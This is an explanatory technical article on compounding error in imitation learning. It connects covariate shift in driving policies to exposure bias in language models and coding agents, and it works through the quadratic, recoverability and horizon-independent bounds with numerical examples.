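# Compounding error in imitation-trained driving and exposure bias in language models

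## How driving policies and language models learn by imitation

In imitation learning, a machine-learning system learns a task from recorded examples of an expert doing it. Engineers have used it since the late 1980s to make vehicles follow roads. Large language models begin training in much the same way, by predicting the next word of human-written text, and many coding agents learn from recorded runs of stronger models. The examples cover the situations the expert encountered, but once the learner acts on its own, its actions can lead to different ones.

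If a steering network trained on recordings of careful drivers turns the wheel slightly too far towards the kerb on a straight road, the next camera image comes from a position that rarely appears in those recordings. The network's next command is therefore less reliable, and the car drifts further towards the kerb. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) describes the same mechanism in steering control, where each mismatch in steering disturbs the vehicle state from which the next command starts, so the car gradually leaves the expert's path even when the error at any one instant is small.

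A language model working as a software agent reads files, runs commands and edits code to fix a bug. Early in its run, it may trace the bug to the wrong file and edit that file. The edit then becomes part of the codebase, and the reasoning behind it becomes part of the text the agent works from. The following steps test the edit, adjust it and add code that depends on it. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) identify this mistake as one that makes an agent's run diverge from the runs it learned from. They also show a real run in which a model spent its first 29 turns looking for a bug without finding it.

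### Basic terms

A *policy* is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what has been observed so far to the next action. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) describes a simulator experiment in which the policy receives the last five frames from a camera and a laser scanner, the car's motion and the course of the lane ahead. The policy outputs throttle, brake and steering values twenty times a second. A language model is also a policy. Its input is the *prefix*, meaning all the text so far, and its output is a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one).

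The *expert* is the source of the behaviour that the policy copies. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) counts existing control programs and historical data as experts, as well as people. Kieto's expert was mostly the simulator's autopilot, which uses exact information about the simulated world. In a language model's first phase of training, the experts are the people who wrote the training text. For Lauffer and colleagues' agents, the expert is a stronger language model. In each case the learner has access to the expert's actions but not to the rule that produced them.

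*Behaviour cloning* is the simplest way to learn from such recordings. It cuts the recordings into separate pairs of situation and action, shuffles them, and adjusts the network until it predicts the action from the situation (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). Kieto's released policy was trained on 236,882 short windows of driving, about 3.3 hours in all.

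The counterpart for text is *teacher forcing*. At every position in a training document, the model receives the preceding text as the author wrote it and predicts the next token. Suppose the author wrote "She flew to Paris" and the model gives most of its probability to "Lyon". Training adjusts the model's weights, but the next prediction still starts from "She flew to Paris", so the wrong guess never enters the model's input.

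In a *rollout*, the policy's own actions determine what it receives next. If a car steers towards the kerb, its next image comes from nearer the kerb, and if a language model sets a story in Lyon, it continues from there. *Covariate shift* is the resulting difference between the situations in the training data and those the learner reaches when it acts. For example, images from beside the kerb are rare in the recordings but common in the rollout. *Exposure bias* is covariate shift in a sequence model, which trains on true prefixes but generates from its own. A story set in Lyon is harmless in itself, but if the earlier text leads the model to put the Eiffel Tower there, the model has seen few examples of how to continue.

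A small prediction error on recordings therefore does not guarantee good driving, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes for robots in general. Kieto's policy matched the expert's steering to within about 0.013 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1, but Kieto explicitly does not treat that figure as evidence of driving ability. The policy did drive for hours without a collision when alone on the simulated roads, though this was observed in the author's own runs, not in a controlled benchmark. The size of the risk from covariate shift thus depends on the task and the data. For example, Kieto's recordings began at slightly random positions and angles in the lane, so they contained some small corrections.

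### One framework for roads and text

Both tasks fit the standard mathematical description of step-by-step decisions, in which a policy picks an action in each state and a transition rule produces the next state. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) describes text generation this way, and the mapping fits in a short table.

| | Driving | Text |
|---|---|---|
| State | the road scene, as the sensors report it | the prefix |
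| Action | a steering, throttle or brake command | the next token |
| Transition | vehicle physics and other traffic | concatenation: the token joins the end of the prefix |
| Expert | a human driver or an autopilot | the authors of the training text, or a stronger model |
| States in training | scenes that the expert's driving produced | true prefixes |
| States in a rollout | scenes that the policy's driving produces | prefixes that contain the model's own tokens |

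State transitions are uncertain in driving, since a gust of wind or a patch of wet road can push even a perfect copy of the expert off its line. In plain text generation, the next state is exactly the previous text plus the chosen token, so every departure from what a human author would have written comes from the model's choice of tokens.

The other difference is how long a mistake stays in the input. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, observe that in the text version of the framework the current state always contains the complete history, because each step adds text and removes none. A wrong sentence therefore stays in the prefix even if the next sentence corrects it. When a car returns to the middle of its lane, its camera image looks ordinary again. The input to Kieto's policy covers only the last quarter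 of a second, so an old swerve soon drops out of it.

### The training loss and the rollout loss

The mapping would be a loose analogy if the two fields trained their systems for different goals. Arora and colleagues show that the goals coincide. Write $\pi$ for the learner, $\pi_E$ for the expert and $T$ for the number of steps. Let $d_E^t$ be the distribution of states at step $t$ when the expert has chosen all the earlier actions, and let $\ell(s,\pi)$ measure how badly the learner matches the expert in state $s$. Behaviour cloning minimises the loss in the expert's situations:

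$$L_{\text{train}}(\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_E^t}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big]$$

Teacher forcing minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each true next token. With $w_t$ for the token at step $t$ and $w_{<t}$ for the prefix before it, the loss is

$$L_{\text{TF}}(\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{w_{<t}\sim d_E^t}\,\mathbb{E}_{w_t\sim \pi_E(\cdot\mid w_{<t})}\big[-\log \pi(w_t\mid w_{<t})\big]$$

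Both expressions sum over steps and average over states that the expert produced. Defining $\ell$ as the inner average in the second formula makes them identical.

Arora and colleagues then make one adjustment. Human text is not fully predictable, so even a perfect copy of the author pays something under this loss. If authors continue "The cat sat on the" with "mat" half the time and "floor" half the time, a model with exactly those probabilities still pays $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$ per prediction. To give the expert a loss of zero they use the log ratio instead:

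$$\ell(w_{<t},\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{w_t\sim \pi_E(\cdot\mid w_{<t})}\left[\log\frac{\pi_E(w_t\mid w_{<t})}{\pi(w_t\mid w_{<t})}\right]$$

In the example, a model that puts 0.9 on "mat" and 0.1 on "floor" has an original loss of about 1.20 and an adjusted loss of 0.51. The difference is again 0.69, as it would be for any other model, because it depends only on the authors' word choices. Subtracting a constant does not change which model minimises the loss, so behaviour cloning with the adjusted loss and teacher forcing lead to the same model.

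Driving policies often use squared error instead of log probabilities, as Kieto's does for steering. The two are closely related, because squared error is, up to constants, the negative log-likelihood of a bell curve of fixed width around the predicted steering value. The equivalence between language-model pre-training and behaviour cloning does not depend on the fairly small models that Arora and colleagues used. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), a theoretical study, also finds that the standard pre-training objective is behaviour cloning with a logarithmic loss.

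*Generalization in Generation* (Schmidt, 2019) argues that training on true prefixes follows from maximising likelihood and is not a careless shortcut. The probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so maximising the probability of the training documents means conditioning on true prefixes. A model with enough capacity could match the training distribution in this way. Schmidt concludes that exposure bias is a failure to generalise well by some measure other than likelihood, and treats teacher forcing as its cause "(if any)". The argument is sound, but a model that matches the training distribution imperfectly will still generate from prefixes that differ from those it was trained on.

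What counts in use is the loss in the learner's own situations. Let $d_\pi^t$ be the distribution of states at step $t$ when the learner has chosen all the earlier actions. The rollout loss is

$$L_{\text{rollout}}(\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi^t}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big]$$

Only the subscript of $d$ has changed, from the expert to the learner, but this makes the loss much harder to minimise. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that when the dynamics are unknown and complex, one can sample the learner's states only by running the learner. Every update to the policy also changes the states on which its loss depends.

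Another obstacle is that the rollout loss compares learner and expert in states the learner reached, so someone must know what the expert would have done there. This is harder for text than for driving. A driving instructor can look at a car beside the kerb and give a steering angle, but *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) notes that it is generally intractable to compute the best next word after whatever words the model has produced so far. A corpus of human writing shows how people continued their own text, and it contains hardly any continuations of the model's.

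### Tokens, turns and the environment

Tool use complicates the mapping because an agent's text can affect its environment. Lauffer and colleagues describe a run as an alternating sequence $E_1, A_1, E_2, A_2, \dots$, in which each $E$ is output from the environment, such as a file's contents or an error message, and each $A$ is a turn by the agent. A turn consists of many tokens, which form some reasoning and then a command. The model generates each turn from the entire sequence before it. The training loss covers only the agent's tokens, because the agent did not choose the environment's. The same pair of losses applies to agents. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) draws the same contrast for a student model that trains on a teacher's states and then has to act in its own.

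A language model agent can drift at the token level. For example, it might type "date.py" when the project's file is named "dates.py". The command then fails, and the prefix contains both the mistake and the error message.

A language model agent can also drift at the level of the turn, where every token is fluent and the command runs, but the decision is wrong. For example, the agent might open the date module when the bug is in the time-zone module. Such an error may barely raise a loss averaged over tokens, since most tokens in the turn would be the same in a good one.

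An agent's mistakes can change its environment. Once a coding agent saves an edit to the wrong file, the codebase is in a state that never occurred in the expert's runs, and tests that used to pass may fail for new reasons.

When a coding agent makes a mistake, an engineer may have to correct both the agent's prefix and the files it edited. Restarting the agent with an empty prefix removes the mistaken reasoning but leaves the edit on disk. If the engineer only restores the file and lets the agent continue, the wrong diagnosis remains in the prefix. A driving policy with a short input history has less of this problem because its drift is almost entirely in the car's position and motion.

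The choice of level also determines what counts as a step, and therefore the *horizon*, the number of steps in a task. One minute of driving at Kieto's rate is 1,200 decisions. Software tasks like those Lauffer and colleagues study take up to 80 turns. If each turn had 200 tokens, an 80-turn run would have 80 steps counted in turns and 16,000 counted in tokens. Any claim about how errors grow with the horizon therefore needs a definition of a step.

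### Origins of the two terms

The driving side of this history starts in 1988 with Pomerleau's *ALVINN*, a small neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University. It drove a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. This first version trained on 1,200 artificial road images rather than on human driving. The images showed the road from many positions and angles. Each label was the curve that would bring the vehicle to the centre of the road seven metres ahead, so the data included corrections from the start. Pomerleau hoped to train later versions on a human driver and foresaw that the network would need examples of returning to the road centre after a mistake as well as of accurate driving.

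Ross and Bagnell (2010) formalized the problem in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Supervised learning assumes that training and test examples come independently from one distribution, but a policy influences its own future inputs. Ross and Bagnell proved a bound on the resulting error that grows with the square of the horizon. Ross and colleagues (2011) cited Kääriäinen's 2006 demonstration of the same quadratic growth in sequence prediction, and tested their own method on handwriting recognition as well as video games. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) described the mismatch for neural text generators in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. Early mistakes return as input and may lead the model into parts of the state space absent from its training. Ranzato and colleagues named this mismatch exposure bias later that year. In 2022,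 Arora and colleagues used the equivalence of the two training losses to extend Ross and Bagnell's bound to language models.

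## How one mistake leads to more

Ross and Bagnell's bound limits how much worse than the expert a policy can do on its own, given how often it disagrees with the expert on recordings. Even a policy with a low error rate on recordings can fail badly. The chapter *An Invitation to Imitation* in the draft textbook *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning* describes a linear model that learned to steer a car in a video game from a person's driving. It quickly drove off the road because of covariate shift. The model was flexible enough for the task, which rules out a poor choice of model, and it did almost as well on held-out recordings as on its training data, which rules out overfitting.

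### Deriving the quadratic bound

Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert at step $t$ when the expert has chosen all the earlier actions, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of these probabilities over the $T$ steps. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 whenever the car is off the road. $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a run. The bound is then

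$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi_E)+T^2\epsilon$$

In *Behavioral Cloning*, a 2018 lecture at Heidelberg University, Sokolov proves it by separating runs with no mistake so far from runs with at least one.

1. Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in the expert's situations. The probability that the first mistake comes at step $i$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_i$.
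2. It follows that the probability of any mistake before step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_1+\dots+\epsilon_{t-1}$.
3. If the learner has made no mistake before step $t$, it can add to the expert's cost at that step only by making one now, which has a probability of at most $\epsilon_t$. If it has made a mistake already, it adds at most 1, because no step costs more than that.
4. The expected extra cost at step $t$ is thus at most $\epsilon_1+\dots+\epsilon_t$.

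Adding up the steps gives

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_E)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\epsilon_i\;=\;\sum_{i=1}^{T}(T-i+1)\,\epsilon_i\;\le\;T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\epsilon_i\;=\;T^2\epsilon$$

The factor $T-i+1$ is the number of steps that a mistake at step $i$ can spoil, counting step $i$ itself. One $T$ in the bound $T^2\epsilon$ comes from the number of steps where the learner can make a mistake, and the other comes from the number of steps each mistake can spoil. If the error rate is the same at every step, the sum is $\epsilon T(T+1)/2$, about half the bound. Only a learner whose errors all fall at the start can reach the full bound.

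The proof assumes nothing about how the learner behaves after a mistake, so it must allow for the worst case. It does assume that $\epsilon$ is the true error rate in the expert's situations, which the error on a finite training set may understate. It also counts any departure from the expert's action as a mistake. This suits a choice between "left" and "right" better than a steering angle, which a learner never matches exactly. *Why Continuous Behavioral Cloning Fails Exponentially* explains that errors can grow faster than quadratically when actions are continuous, as a later section discusses.

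For language models, Arora and colleagues put the total error between $T\epsilon$ and $T^2\epsilon$. The total is $T\epsilon$ if the model errs as often on its own prefixes as on true ones, so that errors don't compound. This is a sensible baseline, but the total can be lower. For example, a car's one wrong turn might take it onto an empty road where it makes no further mistakes.

For the upper end, Arora and colleagues assume that the loss in each situation is at least as large as the probability of a wrong choice. Log loss meets this condition when the expert always makes the same choice, since a model that gives the right token probability $p$ has a loss of $-\log p$, which is at least $1-p$. The adjusted loss can fail the condition when the expert's choices vary, as human authors' do. If an author writes "mat" half the time and "floor" half the time, a perfect copy of that author has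 an adjusted loss of zero but picks a different word from the author in half of all cases. Log loss also has no maximum, and the third step of the proof requires one. The range is a good guide to how errors can accumulate in text, but the proof for driving would need further work to apply to human writing.

### Two cases of quadratic growth

Some tasks reach the quadratic rate. Ross and Bagnell's three-state example, which Sokolov works through, is like a fork in the road. The expert always takes the left branch at the first step and stays on it for the rest of the run. The learner takes the right branch with probability $T\epsilon$ but drives perfectly on the left one. The fork is only one of $T$ steps, so the learner's average error on the expert's recordings is $T\epsilon\cdot\frac{1}{T}=\epsilon$. No recording includes the right branch, where the learner picks the wrong action at every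 step. It therefore makes $T$ errors with probability $T\epsilon$, or $T^2\epsilon$ errors on average.

With $T=100$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, the learner takes the wrong branch in one run out of ten and then gets every later step wrong, so it averages 10 errors per run. In a test on recordings, it would agree with the expert 99.9% of the time.

Kääriäinen's earlier example, which Ross and colleagues cite, concerns sequence prediction and spreads the errors evenly. A classifier labels the items in a sequence, using the label before as part of its input, and the correct label happens to be the same throughout. The classifier copies the previous label except for an occasional slip, with probability $\epsilon$. In training the previous label is always correct, so its error rate is $\epsilon$. On its own output, one slip switches it to the wrong label, and it then copies the wrong label until another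 slip happens to switch it back. The probability that label $t$ is wrong is $\frac{1}{2}\big(1-(1-2\epsilon)^t\big)$, and the expected number of wrong labels is

$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon}+\frac12\;\approx\;\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\,\epsilon\quad\text{for small }\epsilon$$

For the same $T$ and $\epsilon$ this is about 4.7, against 0.1 if the classifier always received the correct previous label. The classifier slips no more often than it did in training, but it continues from labels that are already wrong, and a wrong label raises the chance that the next one is wrong from 0.001 to 0.999. Over a very long sequence half the labels are wrong, so the number of errors eventually grows linearly with $T$ rather than quadratically.

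### How much quick repair saves

The cost of a mistake depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a policy is either on course or off course. When on course it goes off with probability $\epsilon$ per step, and when off course it returns with probability $r$ per step. The probability $q_t$ of being off course at step $t$ follows from the step before:

$$q_t=(1-r)\,q_{t-1}+\epsilon\,(1-q_{t-1}),\qquad q_0=0$$

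Adding up $q_t$ gives the expected number of steps off course. With $\epsilon=0.001$ the results are:

| Chance of undoing an error, per step | 100 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (undone at once) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 1/5 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 5.0 |
| 0 (never undone) | 4.9 | 18.8 | 368 |

In all three rows, a policy that is on course has the same chance of leaving it at each step. An error with a 1/5 chance of repair at each step lasts five steps on average, so the total number of bad steps is roughly five times that in the top row, and it doubles when the run doubles. Without repair, doubling the run from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the total. In a run of 1,000 steps, the policy without repair spends over a third of its time off course. The bound $T^2\epsilon$ is then 1,000, which gives no information because a run of 1,000 steps cannot have more than 1,000 bad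 ones.

The chapter in *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning* advises reading $T$ as an effective horizon, meaning how far one mistake can propagate, rather than as the number of decisions in the task. A car that makes 1,200 decisions a minute but returns to its lane within a second of a mistake has a short effective horizon, however long the journey.

### Recoverability

To turn this into a theorem, Ross and colleagues asked what one wrong action would cost if the expert took over straight afterwards. Let $Q_t(s,a)$ be the expected cost from step $t$ to the end of the run if the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the expert chooses every later action. The recoverability parameter $\mu$ is the smallest number for which

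$$Q_t(s,a)-Q_t(s,\pi_E(s))\le\mu$$

holds for every action, at every step and in every state that the learner can reach. A small $\mu$ means that the expert can put any single mistake right cheaply. If the effect of a mistake halves with every step under the expert's control, for example, its total cost is at most about $1+\frac12+\frac14+\dots=2$, whatever the length of the run.

Let $\epsilon_\pi$ be the learner's average error rate in the situations it reaches itself. Ross and colleagues then prove that

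$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi_E)+\mu T\epsilon_\pi$$

The proof compares mixed runs in which the learner acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert for the rest. The expert takes every step when $t=0$, so the cost is $J(\pi_E)$, and the learner takes every step when $t=T$. Giving the learner one more step leaves the expected cost unchanged if it picks the expert's action there, and adds at most $\mu$ if it does not. The expected increase at each step is therefore at most $\mu$ times the learner's error rate at that step, and the total increase over $T$ steps is at most $\mu T\epsilon_\pi$.

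The new bound can be as large as $T^2\epsilon$, because it uses the learner's error rate in its own situations rather than in the expert's. On the right branch of the fork, suppose the expert would know what to do and would make no further errors after taking over, so that $\mu=1$. The learner's error rate is 0.001 in the expert's situations but 0.1 in its own, because it errs at every step in one run out of ten. The new bound is then $1\times100\times0.1=10$, the same as the old one.

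Expert correction helps by lowering $\epsilon_\pi$. If the expert shows the learner how to drive on the right-hand branch, the learner still takes the wrong turn in one run out of ten but makes no further mistakes. The average number of errors per run falls from 10 to 0.1.

Ross and Bagnell's simplest method of this kind trains a separate policy for each step. The learner drives the first step, the expert drives the second, and the expert's actions there become the training data for the second policy. Each policy trains in the kind of situation it will face, including those caused by earlier policies' mistakes. Training a policy for every step is impractical for long tasks, but DAgger, described in a later section, achieves a similar guarantee with a single policy.

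A learner that has only recordings gets no such benefit, even in a forgiving task, because it has never seen the expert recover. *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) compares learners that have $N$ recorded expert runs with learners that can act for $N$ runs and ask the expert what to do along the way, in tasks with a finite number of states $|S|$. With interaction, the learner's shortfall from the expert's performance can be as low as $\mu|S|T/N$, up to constant and logarithmic factors. For any learner that has only recordings, there is a task with $\mu$ as low as 1 in which the shortfall is of the order of $|S|T^2/N$. With $T=100$ and $\mu=5$, the two rates differ by a factor of 20.

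If one mistake ruins the task, however, asking the expert doesn't help in the worst case. Suppose the right branch is a one-way road with no exit, and every step on it costs 1 no matter who is driving. Then $\mu$ is as large as $T$, so $\mu T$ is again $T^2$. Expert labels for situations on that road can't reduce the cost, because no action there leads back; only making fewer errors at the fork would. Rajaraman and colleagues describe the same construction, a bad state from which even the expert cannot return, and call it pathological because drivers can usually recover from a local mistake.

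Whether AI agents are in the same position depends on what they are allowed to do. A coding agent's wrong edit is easy to undo if the project is under version control, but deleting the only copy of a database is irreversible, like taking the road with no exit. Since $\mu$ is a maximum over all states and actions, a single irreversible command that the agent could run is enough to make it large. The bound can then be far higher than the actual loss, which depends on the mistakes the agent actually makes.

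### LeCun's constant-error argument

The best-known argument that errors must defeat language models is a different one, which the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun has made in talks for several years. On a slide for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) wrote that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed". An autoregressive model generates each token from the tokens before it. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, LeCun takes $e$ to be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks exponentially with length.

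Writing $p=1-e$ for the accuracy per step and $T$ for the number of steps, the probability of success is $p^T$. Setting this equal to a required success rate $s$ and taking logarithms gives the longest task that the model can complete at that rate:

$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model has an even chance of success ($s=0.5$) over about 69 steps at $p=0.99$ and about 693 at $p=0.999$. The horizon is much shorter if the required chance of success is higher. At $p=0.999$, a model can take only about 10 steps before its chance of a flawless run falls below 99%.

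Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw a hopeful conclusion from the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy looks like a small gain on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long. Each doubling of that length needs half the accuracy gain of the previous one, so raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles the length, and raising it to 0.9975 doubles it again. The formula implies that every model fails at some length, but it sets no limit on how much better training can increase that length.

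Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and notes that it assumes a constant error rate, independent errors, and no way to repair an error. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman in which LeCun conceded that independence is a strong assumption and Fridman asked whether a model might correct itself. Sinha and colleagues adopt the assumptions only for their derivation. In their own experiments, which a later section covers, they find that error rates rise during a task.

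The assumption about repair matters most, and it depends on what $e$ counts. If $e$ includes every error, many are repairable, since a model can write a wrong intermediate result, notice it and still give the right answer. If $e$ includes only tokens after which no correct answer is possible, repair is impossible by definition, but $e$ may be extremely small, and there is no obvious reason for it to stay constant. At $e=0.001$, the formula gives an agent run of 16,000 tokens about one chance in nine million of succeeding. For an even chance, unrepairable errors could occur no more than about once in 23,000 tokens. Agents do finish runs of that length, so if they make one error per thousand tokens, they must be able to repair most of them.

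Under covariate shift, errors compound in Ross and Bagnell's sense because an error changes the model's next input and so makes further errors more likely. LeCun's formula does not include this effect, although people often describe the formula as compounding error. If errors are independent and occur at a constant rate, the expected number of wrong tokens is exactly $T\epsilon$, the best case in Arora and colleagues' range. Success becomes exponentially unlikely only because a single error counts as failure.

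Every policy in the table has the same chance of never leaving the course in 100 steps, $0.999^{100}\approx0.905$, because repair can happen only after an error. But many tasks require only that the final result be right, such as writing a program that passes its tests. A policy that never repairs its errors has a 0.905 probability of being on course after 100 steps and 0.37 after 1,000. With a 1/5 chance of repair per step, the probability is about 0.995 at both lengths and does not decline with length.

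Miranda proposes comparing the formula with a two-state chain of this kind, using data on success and length, to test which fits real systems. The relevant systems include a verifier, such as the type-checker of the proof language Lean, which rejects an invalid step so that the model can go back and try again. Such a system is still autoregressive, so Miranda thinks the useful comparison is between models with and without a verifier, not between autoregressive models and other kinds.

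The forum discussion *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* shows how easily the two arguments are confused. A commenter named Razied uses the formula to defend LeCun's conclusion but explains it by covariate shift. In Razied's example, a chatbot analysing a chess game wrongly writes that the queen was captured and continues as if that were true, and chess books contain few such mistakes to learn from. Razied adds that generating one token at a time does not cause the problem, and that behaviour cloning has it too. Training on enough examples of a model's mistakes followed by corrections would keep a model coherent, but Razied doubts that anyone could collect enough of them.

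Another commenter replies that models already revise wrong answers when they reason step by step, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. This refutes the claim that errors only accumulate. Razied accepts the point about factual errors but maintains that long model-written text still becomes very improbable as human writing, so the model has to work far from its training data. The original poster answers that text can be improbable as human writing and still be correct. Razied still worries about covariate shift, which the formula $p^T$ cannot settle because it has no term for how a model behaves after its first mistake.

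## When errors stop compounding and when they grow faster

Ross and Bagnell's bound takes the error rate $\epsilon$ as given, but a learner's error rate depends on how many recordings it trained on. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra start from the number of recordings instead and prove that the quadratic growth can disappear for learners that can represent their expert exactly. Two results from 2025 show that errors can grow with the horizon again if the learner cannot represent the expert, and can grow exponentially if actions are continuous, as steering angles are.

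### Cloning without horizon dependence

The learner has $n$ recorded runs and a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, such as all possible settings of a network's weights. Foster and colleagues first assume that the expert always takes the same action in the same state and that one of the candidates reproduces the expert exactly. The learner picks the candidate with the lowest log loss. If the total cost of a run lies between 0 and $R$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

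$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_E)\;\le\;\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The horizon $T$ does not appear explicitly in the bound. With 2.4 million candidates, 10,000 recordings and $\delta=0.01$, if a run either succeeds or fails, so that $R=1$, the learner fails at most 1.6 percentage points more often than the expert, whether a run has 100 steps or 100,000. If every step can incur a loss of up to 1, then $R=T$ and the bound grows linearly with $T$.

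The proof compares whole runs instead of single steps.

1. Minimising log loss fits the distribution of whole runs, as it does for whole documents in Schmidt's argument. Standard statistics then limits the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's runs and the expert's to about $2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that never overlap.
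2. Let $\rho$ be the probability that learner and expert disagree at least once in a run. It is at most four times the squared distance.
3. The value of $\rho$ is the same whether the learner or the expert is driving, because a run in which they agree at every step is the same run in both cases.
4. A run without any disagreement costs the learner nothing extra, and any other run costs at most $R$ extra. The expected extra cost is therefore at most $R\rho$.

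The third step of the proof moves from the expert's situations to the learner's without losing a factor of $T$. The argument also works when mistakes are irreversible, because it limits the probability of making any mistake at all.

The fork example from the previous section is still consistent with this result. Every recording passes the fork, so $n$ recordings reduce the probability of a wrong turn to the order of $1/n$. Averaged over all $T$ steps, the error rate $\epsilon$ is then about $1/(nT)$, so $T^2\epsilon$ is about $T/n$. The older analysis combined two worst cases that cannot happen together under Foster and colleagues' assumptions. An error rate as high as $1/n$ arises when the learner disagrees with the expert throughout a few runs, and quadratic growth arises when it disagrees at a single crucial step.

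The error can still depend on the horizon through the number of candidate policies. If one network acts at every step, $\Pi$ need not grow with $T$. If the learner has a separate policy for each step, $\ln|\Pi|$ is proportional to $T$, and the error again grows quadratically with $T$ when every step has a cost. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that asking the expert helps for policies of this second kind. Foster and colleagues find no such general advantage when the steps share parameters. They construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every learner has an extra cost of the order of $T/n$, even if it can query the expert during its own runs and any single mistake costs at most 1.

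Queries can still help in particular tasks. Suppose the expert's first move follows a very complicated rule, but the right second move is easy to learn whatever the first move was. A learner with only recordings of the expert has to master the complicated rule, while one that can query the expert may make a poor first move and learn how to correct it.

Human authors and drivers do not always act the same way in the same situation. With such experts, the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, so halving it takes four times as many recordings. The bound still does not depend on $T$ if each run is scored only as a success or failure as a whole. If every step is scored separately, the learner may need on the order of $T^2$ recordings, and querying the expert does not generally help here either.

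For large networks, the guarantee describes how error changes with length but not how large the error is. A billion 16-bit weights make $\ln|\Pi|$ about 11 billion, so the bound falls below 1 only with about 90 billion recordings. Finer measures of a network's complexity can give smaller numbers.

### Four experiments on horizon

To test the theory, Foster and colleagues trained learner networks on runs by expert networks. Each learner had the same architecture as its expert but started from new random weights, so some setting of its weights was certain to match the expert. The researchers scaled the rewards so that the expert's average total per run was at most about 1 at every horizon, and measured regret, which is how far the learner's reward fell below the expert's.

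In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure walks by moving its joints, and in the Atari game Beamrider, the player destroys enemies. As the horizon increased from 50 to 500 steps, regret stayed about the same in Walker2d and fell slightly in Beamrider. This is probably because a longer recording contains more examples of the same skill.

Regret rose with the horizon in the other two tasks, slightly in Car and clearly in Dyck. In Car, a vehicle changes lanes on a grid to avoid randomly placed obstacles and reach a goal $T$ steps away. In Dyck, a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, completes a string of brackets so that they all close in the right order, as when "([" is completed with "])".

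Foster and colleagues attribute both increases to the tasks becoming harder. Walking for 500 steps takes the same skill as walking for 50, but a longer bracket string can require the network to keep track of more open brackets. The candidate policies must then be more complex, which raises the bound through $\ln|\Pi|$. As a rough measure of complexity, they used the logarithm of the product of the sizes of the expert's weight matrices. It rose strongly with $T$ in Dyck and mildly in Car, as the regret did. This fits their explanation, but a rough measure that rises with regret in two tasks doesn't rule out some compounding as well.

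### When the learner cannot represent the expert

No language model reproduces the distribution of all human text, and a small model may be unable to copy a large one. For such cases of misspecification, Rohatgi and colleagues compare the trained model with the best candidate available. Write $D^2(\pi,\pi_E)$ for the squared Hellinger distance between the runs of $\pi$ and those of the expert. The approximation ratio $C$ is the smallest number for which

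$$D^2(\hat\pi,\pi_E)\;\le\;C\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D^2(\pi,\pi_E)+\text{an error that vanishes as } n \text{ grows}$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that training selects. With $C=1$ and enough data, training finds a policy as good as the best candidate. With log loss, $C$ can grow in proportion to the horizon.

Suppose an author has a single fixed 1,000-token answer for each prompt, and consider two models. Model A reproduces every answer perfectly except on one prompt in 2,000, where it gives each correct token a probability of only 0.1. Model B gives every correct token a probability of 0.999. Model A therefore answers about 99.95% of prompts correctly, while Model B completes an answer without error only $0.999^{1000}\approx37\%$ of the time.

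Yet Model A has the higher average log loss, at $1000\ln(10)/2000\approx1.15$ per answer against 1.00 for Model B, so training selects Model B. Model A's failure on its one bad prompt adds to the loss a thousand times, once per token, although the answer is already wrong after the first bad token. With answers of 10 tokens, training would still select Model B, but Model B would fail only 1% of the time, so the wrong choice does more damage as answers get longer. In the extreme case, a model that gives zero probability to something the expert occasionally does has an infinite loss, however good it is otherwise.

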